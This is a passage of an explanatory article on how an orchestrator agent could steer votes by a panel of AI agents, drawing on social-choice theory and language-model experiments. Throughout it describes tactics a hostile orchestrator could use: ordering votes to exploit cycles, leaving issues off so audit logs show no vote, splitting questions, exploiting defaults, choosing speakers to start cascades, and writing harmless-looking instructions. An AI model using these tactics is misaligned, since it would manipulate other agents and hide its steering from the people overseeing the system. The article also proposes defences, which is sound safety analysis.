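Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that in this setting, unless some point beats or ties every other, a chain of majority wins connects any two points. A point that no other beats almost never exists with two or more dimensions. McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). Whoever controls the proposals could therefore lead sincere voters, one majority at a time, from a sensible contract to virtually any other, including one that every voter thinks is worse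 than the first.

Feld and colleagues argue that this overstates what a chair can do in practice. The chair needs to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to notice and act on tiny differences between proposals. The number of votes needed can also be impractical. To show this they use the yolk, which is roughly the centre of the group. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Call its radius r. For an odd number of voters who judge proposals by distance alone, Feld and colleagues show that:

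- One vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre, so k votes can move it at most 2kr.
- The chair can reach any point closer to the centre than the current one in no more than two votes.

So an orchestrator can easily pull a group toward its centre, but pushing it away is slow. If r is 1 and the current proposal is 2 units from the centre, getting it to 12 units from the centre takes at least five votes. The proposals also have to swing back and forth across the plane, which should look odd to anyone who reads them in order.

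Simple rules tighten these limits a lot. If each new proposal must be within 6 units of the last one (with r still 1), a single vote gains at most 0.58 units from 10 units out, instead of 2, and at most 0.2 from 30 units out. If the status quo must enter last, the outcome has to beat it directly, so a long chain of votes gains the chair nothing.

Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to shrink, relative to the spread of opinions, as the number of voters grows. Their result is therefore less reassuring for a panel of three or five agents, which may have quite a large yolk. Their distances also assume that preferences depend only on closeness to an ideal point, and it's not clear that a language model judges contracts in anything like that way.

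### How often is there a cycle to exploit?

Under the amendment procedure with sincere agents, the orchestrator can change the winner by reordering the votes only if there is a cycle among the leading options or, in some cases, a tie. Such cycles are rare in large human elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other head to head, in all but two of 538 ranked elections in the United States, 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections it examined. One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, where, head to head, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

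Condorcet winners are less common in small groups. In the same study, only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls had one. Those polls are closer in size to a panel of agents, and the ones with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots. The other 26% include ties as well as cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two. In that collection, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other option but lost to none, and about 6% had neither. For rankings of cities, the three figures were 37%, 28% and 35%.

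Bredereck and colleagues took 135 real sets of rankings, each with an odd number of voters, and counted how many of the losing options could have won under a different order. With three or four options, the average share was zero for the amendment procedure and 15.7% for the successive procedure. With five or more, it was 3.5% and 8.1%. They conclude that controlling the outcome through the order is typically impossible. However, some of these electorates had thousands of voters, so the averages may understate an orchestrator's power over a panel of five agents.

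The closest figure for language models comes from *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026). The researchers built 3,600 sets of comparisons, each covering seven AI systems, and found a majority cycle among three of the systems in 34.69% of the sets. The "voters" in each set were five questions on which a single model had scored the seven systems, and the researchers had deliberately grouped systems of similar ability, so the figure doesn't measure how often panels of agents disagree in cycles. A cycle among three weak systems also wouldn't stop a stronger one from being the Condorcet winner. Still, the result shows that cycles are common when the options are close in quality and the votes are few.

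As a rough baseline, if three agents each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) would produce a cycle. Real agents don't rank at random, though. Copies of one model with similar instructions will probably agree too much to form many cycles, while specialists who care about different things, like those on the supplier panel, may form more. An orchestrator that handles hundreds of decisions can run most votes honestly and wait for a cycle in one that matters.

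### The order of options within a message

The orchestrator also lists the options in the text that each agent reads, and a language model's choice can depend on the order of that list. Because the listing order can change the agents' answers, it can influence the outcome without a cycle in majority preferences, and even if there is only one vote.

The effect of order is largest when little else distinguishes the options. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools. When both had neutral descriptions, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first one in 80% to 97% of trials. Claude picked the first in only 21%, so it strongly preferred the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested AI shopping agents, which chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials and in about 65% when little distinguished the products. When products had the same price, the first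 position had a very strong effect, but a price difference of 3.2% or less cancelled it for the price-sensitive models. For GPT-4o mini, the price difference had to be 14%.

The direction of the order effect isn't consistent either. When *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave models three products to choose from, listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were mostly small, but GPT-5-mini leaned up to 15.8 points toward the first option or 23.3 points toward the last, depending on how the researchers asked the question. An orchestrator would have to test its own agents with its own wording before relying on order effects.

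Several other recent studies found little bias. In *PerSo* (2026), models judged which of two people was more persuasive. Twelve of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three favoured the second. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had models choose from 48 songs and found low position bias in most models, and more in human participants. In the escalation scenarios of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude picked the first of five listed answers 22.1% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance. That difference is statistically significant across 29,580 answers, but it would rarely change a decision.

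Newer models still show the effect, though it seems smaller than it used to be on questions with a clear answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites early work in which reordering the options changed accuracy by roughly 13% to 75%. It also cites a 2026 test of four commercial models in which position bias could be detected only on material the models got right about 60% to 95% of the time. That fits the rest of the evidence, because a model that is sure of its answer picks it wherever it appears. The models named in these studies are mostly from early 2026 or before, so the size of the effect in the newest models is uncertain.

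Long lists may be a separate problem. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested mostly small open models on lists of 5 to 160 options. As the lists grew, the models' choices shifted toward the early entries, and they had more trouble finding a correct answer near the end. An orchestrator could make an option less likely to be chosen by putting it at the bottom of a very long list.

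In the supplier case, a small effect of list position could change the result. Alder beats Birch by one vote, and one of Alder's three supporters is the legal agent, whose first choice is Cedar. If the legal agent is nearly indifferent between Alder and Birch, listing Birch in the favoured position might change its vote. Birch would then beat both rivals, making it the Condorcet winner, and the amendment procedure would choose it whatever the voting order. Nobody has tested this combination of list position and amendment voting.

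### One ranked ballot

The obvious remedy is to have each agent rank all the options once, on its own, and to compute the winner with ordinary code. The orchestrator then has no sequence of votes to arrange. If a Condorcet winner exists, the code can find it from the ballots and choose it.

The ballot still has to list the options in some order, so the code should shuffle them separately for each agent. It could also ask each agent several times and combine the answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) provides a template, which is to present each question with its options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Lin and colleagues found that combining answers over shuffled lists raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points when there were 160 options. The disadvantage is that repeated asking requires more calls to the model.

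In a cycle, the result depends on the counting rule. With the five supplier ballots:

- Instant run-off eliminates Cedar, which has the fewest first choices, and Alder beats Birch by three to two.
- A points system that gives two points for a first place and one for a second has Birch winning with six points, ahead of Alder with five and Cedar with four.
- Minimax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, produces a tie between Alder and Birch.

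An orchestrator that picks the voting rule or the tie-break after seeing the ballots can still choose between Alder and Birch, so someone else has to fix the rule and the tie-break in advance. In real elections, the choice of rule can change the winner. Todd and Volić compared their own counting method with three established ones in 16 elections that had no Condorcet winner, and it picked the same winner as the others in only six. A rule can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten each rival head to head, but instant run-off eliminated him first.

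Ranked ballots also don't guarantee honest rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, every rule that picks a single winner from the ballots without using chance either lets one voter always decide the outcome or sometimes lets a voter do better by misreporting its ranking. The supplier panel has the second problem under instant run-off. The security agent ranks Birch first, Cedar second and Alder last, and if every agent votes honestly, Alder wins. If the security agent puts Cedar first instead, Birch has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. The integration agent's ballot then goes to Cedar, which beats Alder by three to two. An orchestrator that wanted Cedar might only have to tell the security agent, truthfully, that Birch would lose the run-off.

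## Which options and questions reach the vote

A ranked ballot, counted under a rule fixed in advance, takes away an orchestrator's control over the order of votes. But agents can rank only the options on the ballot. Before any vote, someone decides which options to list, whether to offer them separately or in bundles, and whether to pose the decision as one question or several. In a system like Magentic, the orchestrator makes those choices.

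The evidence on controlling which options and questions reach the vote comes mostly from theorems about voters with fixed preferences, plus a few studies of people. For language models, it comes from a recent set of bargaining games in which the model that set the agenda was selfish but had no hidden goal.

### Leaving options off and adding them

The orchestrator's simplest move is to leave an option off the shortlist, as when Birch won the contract because Alder wasn't listed. Adding an option can also change the result. If the group picks the bid with the most first choices, Alder and Birch tie at two each. But if the orchestrator lists Alder twice, as a standard and a premium package, and the price agent prefers one while the support agent prefers the other, Birch leads with two votes and no other bid has more than one. Counting head-to-head wins prevents this, because both versions of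 Alder still beat Birch by three to two.

An orchestrator can also keep a whole issue off the agenda. In *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, Barberà and Gerber find that legislators' chances of winning on some issues and losing on others are enough to explain why they settle some issues in a text and leave others open. Under both the amendment procedure and voting by quota, the size of the agenda can vary widely, depending on rather volatile details of the voters' preferences.

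Their legislators take one another into account when choosing the agenda, whereas an orchestrator may choose it alone. An orchestrator that favours Birch could ask the agents to settle the price and the start date but never raise the right to cancel, which they would have insisted on. Birch's standard terms would then apply, and the log would contain no vote on cancellation for an auditor to question.

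Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) show in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* that when a group forms its own agenda, any Pareto efficient voting rule (one that never picks an option when everyone prefers another) gives the same equilibrium outcomes as it would with an agenda that includes every option. A short list of options may therefore be harmless when the participants can change it, and the danger arises when only the orchestrator can edit it.

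### Options voted on in groups

A meeting can't vote on each of hundreds of options, so somebody has to sort them into groups and ask the members to choose between the groups first.

The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine had this problem in a large flying club they belonged to, as they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to decide how many aircraft to have and of which types. Preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, so they wrote a series of questions meant to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

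The club might have chosen that fleet anyway, so the researchers then tested agendas on committees in the laboratory. To predict an agenda's effect, they needed a model of how people vote between groups of options, and they considered three rules. A voter might choose the group that contains their favourite option, avoid the group that contains their least favourite, or choose the group with the higher average value.

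The differences matter. Say that Cedar has dropped out, and that Alder and Birch each offer a one-year and a three-year contract. The agents' rankings are now:

- The price and support agents rank them Alder 1, Birch 1, Alder 3, Birch 3.
- The security and integration agents rank them Birch 3, Alder 1, Alder 3, Birch 1. They want Birch, but only for long enough to repay the cost of switching.
- The legal agent ranks them Birch 1, Alder 1, Birch 3, Alder 3.

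Alder's one-year contract is the Condorcet winner. It beats Alder's three-year contract unanimously, Birch's one-year contract by four to one and Birch's three-year contract by three to two. The orchestrator can ask about either the supplier or the length first.

| How agents vote between groups | Supplier first | Length first |
|---|---|---|
| For the group with their favourite | Birch, one year | Alder, one year |
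| Against the group with their last choice | Alder, one year | Alder, one year |
| For the group with the higher average | Depends on how strongly they feel | Alder, one year |
| By looking ahead to the second vote | Alder, one year | Alder, one year |

In the top row, the security and integration agents vote for Birch because they like its three-year contract, and the legal agent's vote gives them a majority. The legal agent then joins the remaining two agents in choosing the one-year contract, the option the security and integration agents like least. An orchestrator working for Birch would therefore ask "Which supplier?" first, as most people would anyway.

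The orchestrator would still have to guess which rule its agents follow. It could try to influence that rule through its instructions, for example by telling each agent to vote for the supplier that made its preferred bid. The wording of a question and the grouping of options can therefore work together, though no experiment has tested this on a panel of models.

Plott and Levine claimed only that controlling a decision through the agenda alone appears possible "within a range of circumstances". They didn't know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the effect.

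Looking ahead protects the group in this example, but it won't always do so. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) finds that agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters, when they can take any form that common parliamentary practice permits than when they must follow the amendment form. According to the paper, earlier theorists had concluded that strategic voting greatly reduces a setter's power, but they had assumed that every agenda follows the amendment form. Many real agendas don't, including those in the US Congress. The paper also proves some limits on the agenda's influence.

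Strategic voting also requires the agents to know what the others want. *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information* (1988) shows that without this knowledge a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best. Nonbinding straw polls can then change the outcome. An orchestrator that has privately collected all the rankings knows the agents' preferences even if the agents don't know each other's, and it may also decide whether they hold a straw poll.

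### One question or several

Three agents have to decide whether a software product is ready. The company's rule is that it ships only if the tests passed and the licence is clear.

| | Tests passed? | Licence clear? | Ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the orchestrator asks the agents whether to ship, they vote no by two to one. If it asks about the two conditions and applies the company's rule, each condition passes by two to one and the product ships. All the agents are consistent and honest, and both procedures are reasonable.

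When approval requires every condition to hold, voting on each condition separately can only turn a no into a yes, because any majority that wants to ship the product also accepts every condition. The same is true when any one of several faults is enough to block the product and the group votes on each fault separately. But when any one of several grounds is enough for approval, voting on each ground separately can only turn a yes into a no, because the agents in favor may rely on different grounds and none may get a majority.

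The gap can get much wider with more conditions. If five agents vote on five conditions and each agent doubts a different one, every condition passes four to one, although all five agents think the product shouldn't ship.

If three agents answered the two questions at random, 6 of the 64 possible combinations (9.4%) would give the pattern in the table. Like the figure for random rankings earlier, this is only a rough baseline.

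List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, starts from a court of three judges with the same pattern of views, a case known in law and economics as the doctrinal paradox. He then examines what happens when a group decides connected questions one at a time. If the group's previous answers imply an answer to the next question, it accepts that answer whatever the majority thinks. Otherwise, the majority decides.

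In the shipping case, the orchestrator could first ask whether to ship and get a no, then ask about the tests and get a yes. Those two answers imply that the licence isn't clear, so the group has to record a no on the licence, even though two of the three agents think it is clear.

List's example is a government of three ministers. Each wants to raise spending on two of three items (education, health care and defence), and each item has two supporters. All three ministers oppose a tax rise but agree that raising spending on all three items would require one. If they vote on tax first, they reject the rise, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to refuse it for defence. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass, and the government is committed to a tax rise that every minister opposes.

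List proves that changing the order of questions can reverse the group's answer on some proposition exactly when the majority's views, taken together, are inconsistent. He also shows that every method that combines votes proposition by proposition, treats voters equally and always produces a complete set of answers is subject to order effects for some sets of views.

Requiring a larger majority can prevent the order of questions from reversing an answer. With m distinct propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a threshold of more than (m − 1)/m of the votes guarantees that no two orders of the questions lead to opposite answers. The shipping case has three propositions, so each would need more than two thirds of the votes, which is all three agents or four in a panel of five. The group will then leave many questions undecided, and the order can still affect which ones.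 Majority voting is also safe from this kind of steering when the agents can be arranged in a line, for instance from cautious to bold, so that on every proposition the supporters are all on one side of the opponents.

The conditions in the shipping case at least come from a company rule that an auditor can look up. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) describes a chair who invents the subquestions. A central bank's board has three members, and only the first expects prices to rise. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, so he replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would raise prices. The first member says yes to both. The second doubts the growth but accepts the link, and the third expects growth but doubts the link. Both statements pass by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices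 will rise.

This gives the orchestrator more power than choosing between a fixed question and its fixed parts, because a question about prices can be split in many ways. An orchestrator that has read the agents' first responses could test splits against them, before any vote, until it finds one that produces the result it wants.

Dietrich shows that it is very hard to find a voting rule that prevents this. If the agenda has more than one issue and changing it must never reverse any of the group's judgments, stated or implied, the rule must either follow a single member or give the same answer whatever the members think. Weaker guarantees are easier to get for some kinds of questions. For instance, majority voting works well when the questions are cut-offs on a single scale, such as whether the bill will stay under 10,000, under 20,000 or under 30,000.

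His model assumes that the members' judgments don't depend on which questions the chair asks. This may well be false for language models. A different question could lead an agent to a different conclusion, which would give the orchestrator another way to steer. But an agent that notices where the two questions lead might object. An easy precaution is to have the agents answer the overall question as well as its parts. The record will then show any mismatch between the overall answer and the answers to the parts, and a rule written beforehand can determine which counts.

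### One proposal against a default

An orchestrator can make a single proposal and ask the agents to accept or reject it, instead of giving them a list of options. The default, which is the outcome if the vote fails, determines how far the orchestrator can steer the decision.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse a "setter", an official who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to the voters. The voters would like to hold out for the median voter's preferred budget, but nobody offers it.

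For a version with agents, let the supplier panel decide how many user licences to buy. The middle agent thinks 100 is right, two agents want fewer and two want more, and each prefers numbers closer to its own ideal. If the vote fails, the company keeps the 40 licences it has. The orchestrator, which wants to buy as many as possible, can get 160 approved. The middle agent finds 160 exactly as bad as 40 (Romer and Rosenthal count a tie as a yes), and the two agents who want more licences support it. In general, if the middle agent's ideal is m and the default is s, with s below m, the orchestrator can get

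2m − s

With a default of 80, the orchestrator could get at most 120, while with a default of zero it could get 200. If the default were 100 or more, the orchestrator couldn't raise it. A worse default gives the orchestrator more power. Romer and Rosenthal therefore conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because rejecting the budget would no longer leave them with no service.

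Until 1987, an Oregon school district that lost its budget vote often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's budget in dollar terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

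The model assumes that the setter knows the voters' preferences and there is only one vote. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that it imposes "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". But the model may understate an orchestrator's power over the default. The setter can't control the default, which the law usually fixes, while an orchestrator may be able to choose it or at least be the only source of information about it. Agents who hear only that the current contract lapses on Friday will probably accept a worse deal than agents who know that it can be renewed for a month.

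### Several proposals in real time

An orchestrator may be able to make another proposal after each vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who can do this for a limited number of rounds. In each round, the group votes between the setter's proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. The voters foresee everything that will follow. The setter can't make binding promises about later proposals, which one might expect to weaken it.

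Their example has the same three rankings as the four-option case in the discussion of voting order, under different letters. With the letters used there, they are:

- Agent 1: Y > X > W > Z
- Agent 2: W > Z > Y > X
- Agent 3: Z > Y > X > W

Y is the default option, and every agent prefers it to X. The orchestrator likes X best, followed by W, Z and Y. If it had to announce a fixed order of votes, the best result it could get from agents who look ahead would be W. With three rounds and no fixed order, it gets X by proposing Z, then W, then X, each of which passes.

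To see why, work backwards:

1. In the last round, the orchestrator proposes its favourite among the options that would beat the default. If the default is W, the result is X. If it is Z, the result is W, and if it is Y, the result is Z.
2. In the second round, the default is Z and the orchestrator proposes W. A yes leads to X and a no leads to W. Agents 1 and 3 prefer X to W, so they vote yes.
3. In the first round, the default is Y and the orchestrator proposes Z. A yes again leads to X. After a no, the orchestrator has two rounds left, which is enough to get from Y to W. Agents 1 and 3 again vote yes.

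Agents 1 and 3 would both rather keep Y, but they can't. If Y lasted until the final round, the orchestrator would propose Z, and agents 2 and 3 would vote for it. Looking ahead only lets the agents see that their actual choice is between X and W.

The same three proposals also work if the agents don't look ahead, so the orchestrator doesn't have to know whether they do. It can make its best available proposal each time.

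Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that this power depends on a condition they call manipulability. For every option except the setter's favourite, there must be another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. The result assumes that there are finitely many options, that no one is indifferent between any two of them, and that the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one. The setter then gets its favourite from every starting point if and only if the condition holds.

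In the original supplier case, whether the condition holds depends on the orchestrator's second choice. Suppose Alder is the default and Birch is the orchestrator's favourite. If the orchestrator ranks Cedar second, it proposes Cedar first. The agents know that rejecting Cedar would still lead to Cedar in the next round, while accepting it leads to Birch. Four of the five prefer Birch to Cedar, so they vote yes and Birch wins. If the orchestrator ranks Cedar last, the agents know that it won't propose Cedar in the last round, so they can safely reject it in the first, and Alder stays.

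The condition also fails if there is a Condorcet winner other than the setter's favourite, because no proposal can replace that option if the group starts from it. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that the condition almost always holds when proposals can vary along three or more dimensions and voters prefer proposals closer to their ideals. Given enough rounds, the setter can then get as close as it likes to its own ideal, even if the voters largely agree with one another and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. With one dimension the setter has much less power, and with two the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals.

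A setter with a two-dimensional problem therefore gains by adding a third issue, even one already settled the way it wants. For example, an orchestrator negotiating price and length could add the level of support. Side payments make any problem manipulable under any voting rule that gives no voter a veto. Under simple majority, three rounds are then enough.

These results depend on having a final round. In other models, where talks can go on forever, the setter has much less power. The theory also assumes that the agents have perfect foresight and fully know the orchestrator's preferences, which wouldn't be true of real agents. Nobody has tested a panel of language models against a setter of this kind. Limiting the number of proposals still seems a sensible precaution. With only one round, the orchestrator in the example would have got Z, its third choice.

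### Language models as agenda setters

In experiments from November 2026, reported in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali had one language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another, the setter, chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three voted. If the vote failed, everyone got a fallback payoff.

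One of the games had these payoffs:

| Plan | Setter | Requesting party | Third party | Groups better off than under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan the setter offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The plan needed all three votes, so when the requesting party voted no, everyone got the fallback. The setter got 41 points instead of the 57 it could have had. The voting record would show only that the requesting party had blocked a deal, not that it had asked for one that would have helped everyone.

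This was the usual result. In the last set of 60 games, run with Qwen3-Next-80B, the requesting party always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The setter offered such a plan in only 6 games, and in the other 54 its plan would have hurt the requesting party. Picking one of the four plans at random would have done better, since two of them benefited all three groups. A second copy of the setter saw the same information plus the last column of the table, which gave the number of groups that would gain. It offered a plan that benefited all three groups in 31 of the 60 games, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5).

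Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party that stood to lose vetoed all 83 of the others. An orchestrator with voters like these could easily work out which proposals can pass. But the experiment made voting easy. Each voter saw its own payoff under the offer next to its payoff under the fallback, figures that an agent judging a supplier's bid doesn't get. Fuad Ali had also screened the model beforehand for its ability to vote in line with its payoffs.

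In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, the voting rule strongly affected which offers passed. The study tested each rule in 24 votes, using 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions. With a simple majority, 15 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. When an offer needed all three votes, only two passed, and both helped everyone. None of the 15 harmful offers would have passed under unanimity with the same votes.

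So a setter can pass a proposal that harms one member, even when everyone votes honestly, as long as a majority gains. A veto prevents this, but it leaves the group with the fallback most of the time. An orchestrator that wanted to keep the current supplier could exploit this by repeatedly proposing deals it knows one agent must reject. This is an inference, because the setters in these games wanted an agreement that benefited them.

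A further test comes closer to measuring how well a model can use this power. Fuad Ali returned to 36 recorded game histories and asked GPT-4.1 for new final offers. Some setters also received a count of the groups that would gain from each plan, a reminder of the number of votes needed, and an instruction to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. This help raised by 31.9 percentage points the rate at which setters chose their own best plan among those that should pass. A hostile orchestrator could produce the same count with a few lines of code. Nobody voted on these offers, so the test does not show whether they would have passed.

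None of the setters had a goal that was hidden from the other parties or chosen by an attacker. They couldn't write new plans, change the fallback or split the question, and each made a single final offer from a short list with known payoffs. The same model played all three roles in each study, and both models date from 2025. Newer models might be more skilful setters, but they might also be harder to exploit as voters, so it isn't clear which side would gain.

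If the requesting party's plan had always been put to a vote, all 60 of the final games would have had a plan on the ballot that helps everyone. Fuad Ali didn't run that version of the games. It would be easy to add a rule to a real system that lets any agent put an option on the ballot and prevents the orchestrator from taking it off.

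## Who speaks first

When agents answer one after another, the later ones see what the earlier ones said. An orchestrator that picks each speaker, as in AutoGen's selector chat, can therefore decide whose opinion the others see before they form their own, even if the ballot is complete and nobody can tamper with the count.

Experiments on language models have given different results on how much speaking order matters. In some, the first speaker has a large advantage. In others, later opinions have more influence, or hardly any agents change their answers. Nobody seems to have tested a hostile orchestrator that sets the speaking order, though one study did arrange opinions to favour a chosen answer. Theoretical work on speaking order is older than these experiments and reaches clearer conclusions.

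### How two answers can outweigh three

Suppose the five agents have to settle a question of fact, such as whether Alder's or Birch's software will run faster on the company's servers. Each agent has run one test and knows only its own result, and the tests are equally reliable. Three tests favour Alder and two favour Birch, so if all five agents answer at the same time, Alder wins three to two.

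Now the orchestrator calls on the agents one at a time, starting with the two whose tests favour Birch:

1. The first agent has only its own test to go on and says Birch.
2. The second agent's test agrees with what it has just heard, so it says Birch too.
3. The third agent's test favours Alder. But it can work out that two tests favoured Birch, which outweighs its own result, so it says Birch.
4. The fourth agent realises that the third would have said Birch whatever its test showed, and ignores that answer. This still leaves two tests for Birch against its own for Alder, and it says Birch.
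5. The fifth agent reasons in the same way and says Birch.

The agents vote unanimously for the supplier that most of the evidence was against, even though none of them made a mistake. Economists call this an information cascade, which the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines as a situation in which an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private information.

Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, describe when a cascade starts. While neither answer leads by more than one, each agent reports its own evidence. Once an answer leads by two, every later agent follows it. If each agent's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that a long line of agents settles on the wrong answer is

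(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7 this is 15.5%, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it. A simultaneous vote among hundreds of such agents would almost never be wrong.

With five agents in a random order, a cascade adds few errors. At p = 0.7, the rule gives a wrong decision in about 18% of cases, compared with 16% for a simultaneous vote. But if an orchestrator knows everyone's evidence and wants the wrong answer, it can get that answer in 47% of cases, because it only has to find two agents with misleading evidence and let them speak first. In the software example, Birch wins in just one of the ten possible orders of two Birch results and three Alder results.

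### What the orchestrator has to know

The orchestrator first has to find the right agents to open with. It could ask all five for their opinions privately, then start the official discussion in whatever order suits it. It may not need to ask, because agents with known instructions and models often have predictable leanings.

The orchestrator also has to know how the agents treat one another's answers. In the example, an agent with evenly balanced evidence goes by its own test. If it deferred to the previous speaker instead, a single Birch answer at the start would be enough to make the others follow. If the agents ignored one another, the order wouldn't matter. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that, in a model where language-model agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, they end up in a cascade after finitely many steps,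 though real agents may not reason that way.

An orchestrator could measure how its own agents behave. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated social networks whose agents are told how many of their contacts have shared a post, then decide whether to share it. The researchers could predict from measurements of a single agent whether a post would spread through the network and how many initial sharers it needed. The predictions failed when the measurements ignored how many contacts had shared the post. An orchestrator could presumably test a copy of one panel member in the same way, although judging a supplier's bid is more complicated than sharing a post.

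A cascade is also weaker when agents share their evidence along with their verdicts. In the software example, the third agent would still say Birch, but it would also report that its own test favoured Alder. The fourth agent would then count two results for each supplier, go by its own test and say Alder. The fifth would also say Alder. Birch would still win the first round by three to two, but in a second round everyone would see that the tests favour Alder. So sharing evidence helps only if the discussion continues and the evidence reaches everyone.

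Finally, the agents have to be unsure of the answer and not suspect that the orchestrator chose the order to influence them. Each agent on the original supplier panel has its own priorities, and if those are fixed, hearing the others won't change a sincere vote. An agent that knew why the orchestrator had picked the opening speakers would give their answers much less weight.

### A 21-point advantage for going first

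Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effect of speaking order in groups of three agents. Each group had one stronger model, which spoke either first or last, and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each seeing everything said before, and a majority vote on their final answers determined the group's answer. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA and AQuA-RAT.

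To see which model had more influence, the researchers also put every question to each model alone. They then looked only at contested cases, in which the stronger and weaker models had answered differently alone and the debate ended on one of those two answers. About 45% of the questions qualified. They counted the stronger model as prevailing if the debate ended on its answer, right or wrong.

| Position of the stronger model, and instructions | Contested cases in which it prevailed | Accuracy of the group |
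|---|---|---|
| First | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Last, with an instruction to be less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Last and less agreeable, with more agreeable weaker models | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Last, with an instruction to be more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

When the stronger model moved from speaking first to speaking last, its influence fell by 21 points, but the group's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. On balance, the move changed the winning side in about 9% of all questions, so most of these changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see a slightly worse system and miss the larger change in influence, which matters to an orchestrator steering the group toward a particular answer.

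Some of that disadvantage may come from being outnumbered. When the stronger model speaks last, the two copies of the weaker model will often have already agreed with each other, whereas when it speaks first, there is no opposition yet. The experiment only compares the two orders as wholes, so it can't separate the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of speaking last.

The advantage of going first shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra percentage point of difference between the two models' solo accuracy. That difference averaged 21 points, so order may matter even more in a panel of equally accurate models, which Xu and colleagues didn't test. Both of the stronger models were versions of Gemini Flash, so the result may partly reflect how Gemini Flash models debate.

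As a remedy, they tried giving the models instructions about personality. Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" traits in psychology, is roughly the tendency to accommodate other people. Making the late speaker less agreeable restored slightly less than half of its lost influence and most of the lost accuracy. Making the weaker models more agreeable as well gave the stronger one even more influence, but accuracy fell. The weaker models evidently contributed something, because the group was more accurate than the stronger model alone (62.3%) in either speaking order.

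An orchestrator that writes the agents' instructions could use the same method in reverse. When Xu and colleagues made the late speaker more agreeable, it lost more than half of the contested cases, and the group did slightly worse than the stronger model would have done alone. They were studying agreeableness, and their orchestrator had no target answer, but an instruction to be cooperative would look harmless in almost any log.

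### How long the effect lasts

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) found that speaking order had an effect that faded. Language models played a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and debated in all six possible speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. A separate model scored how strongly each speaker agreed with a statement on the topic, from 1 to 7.

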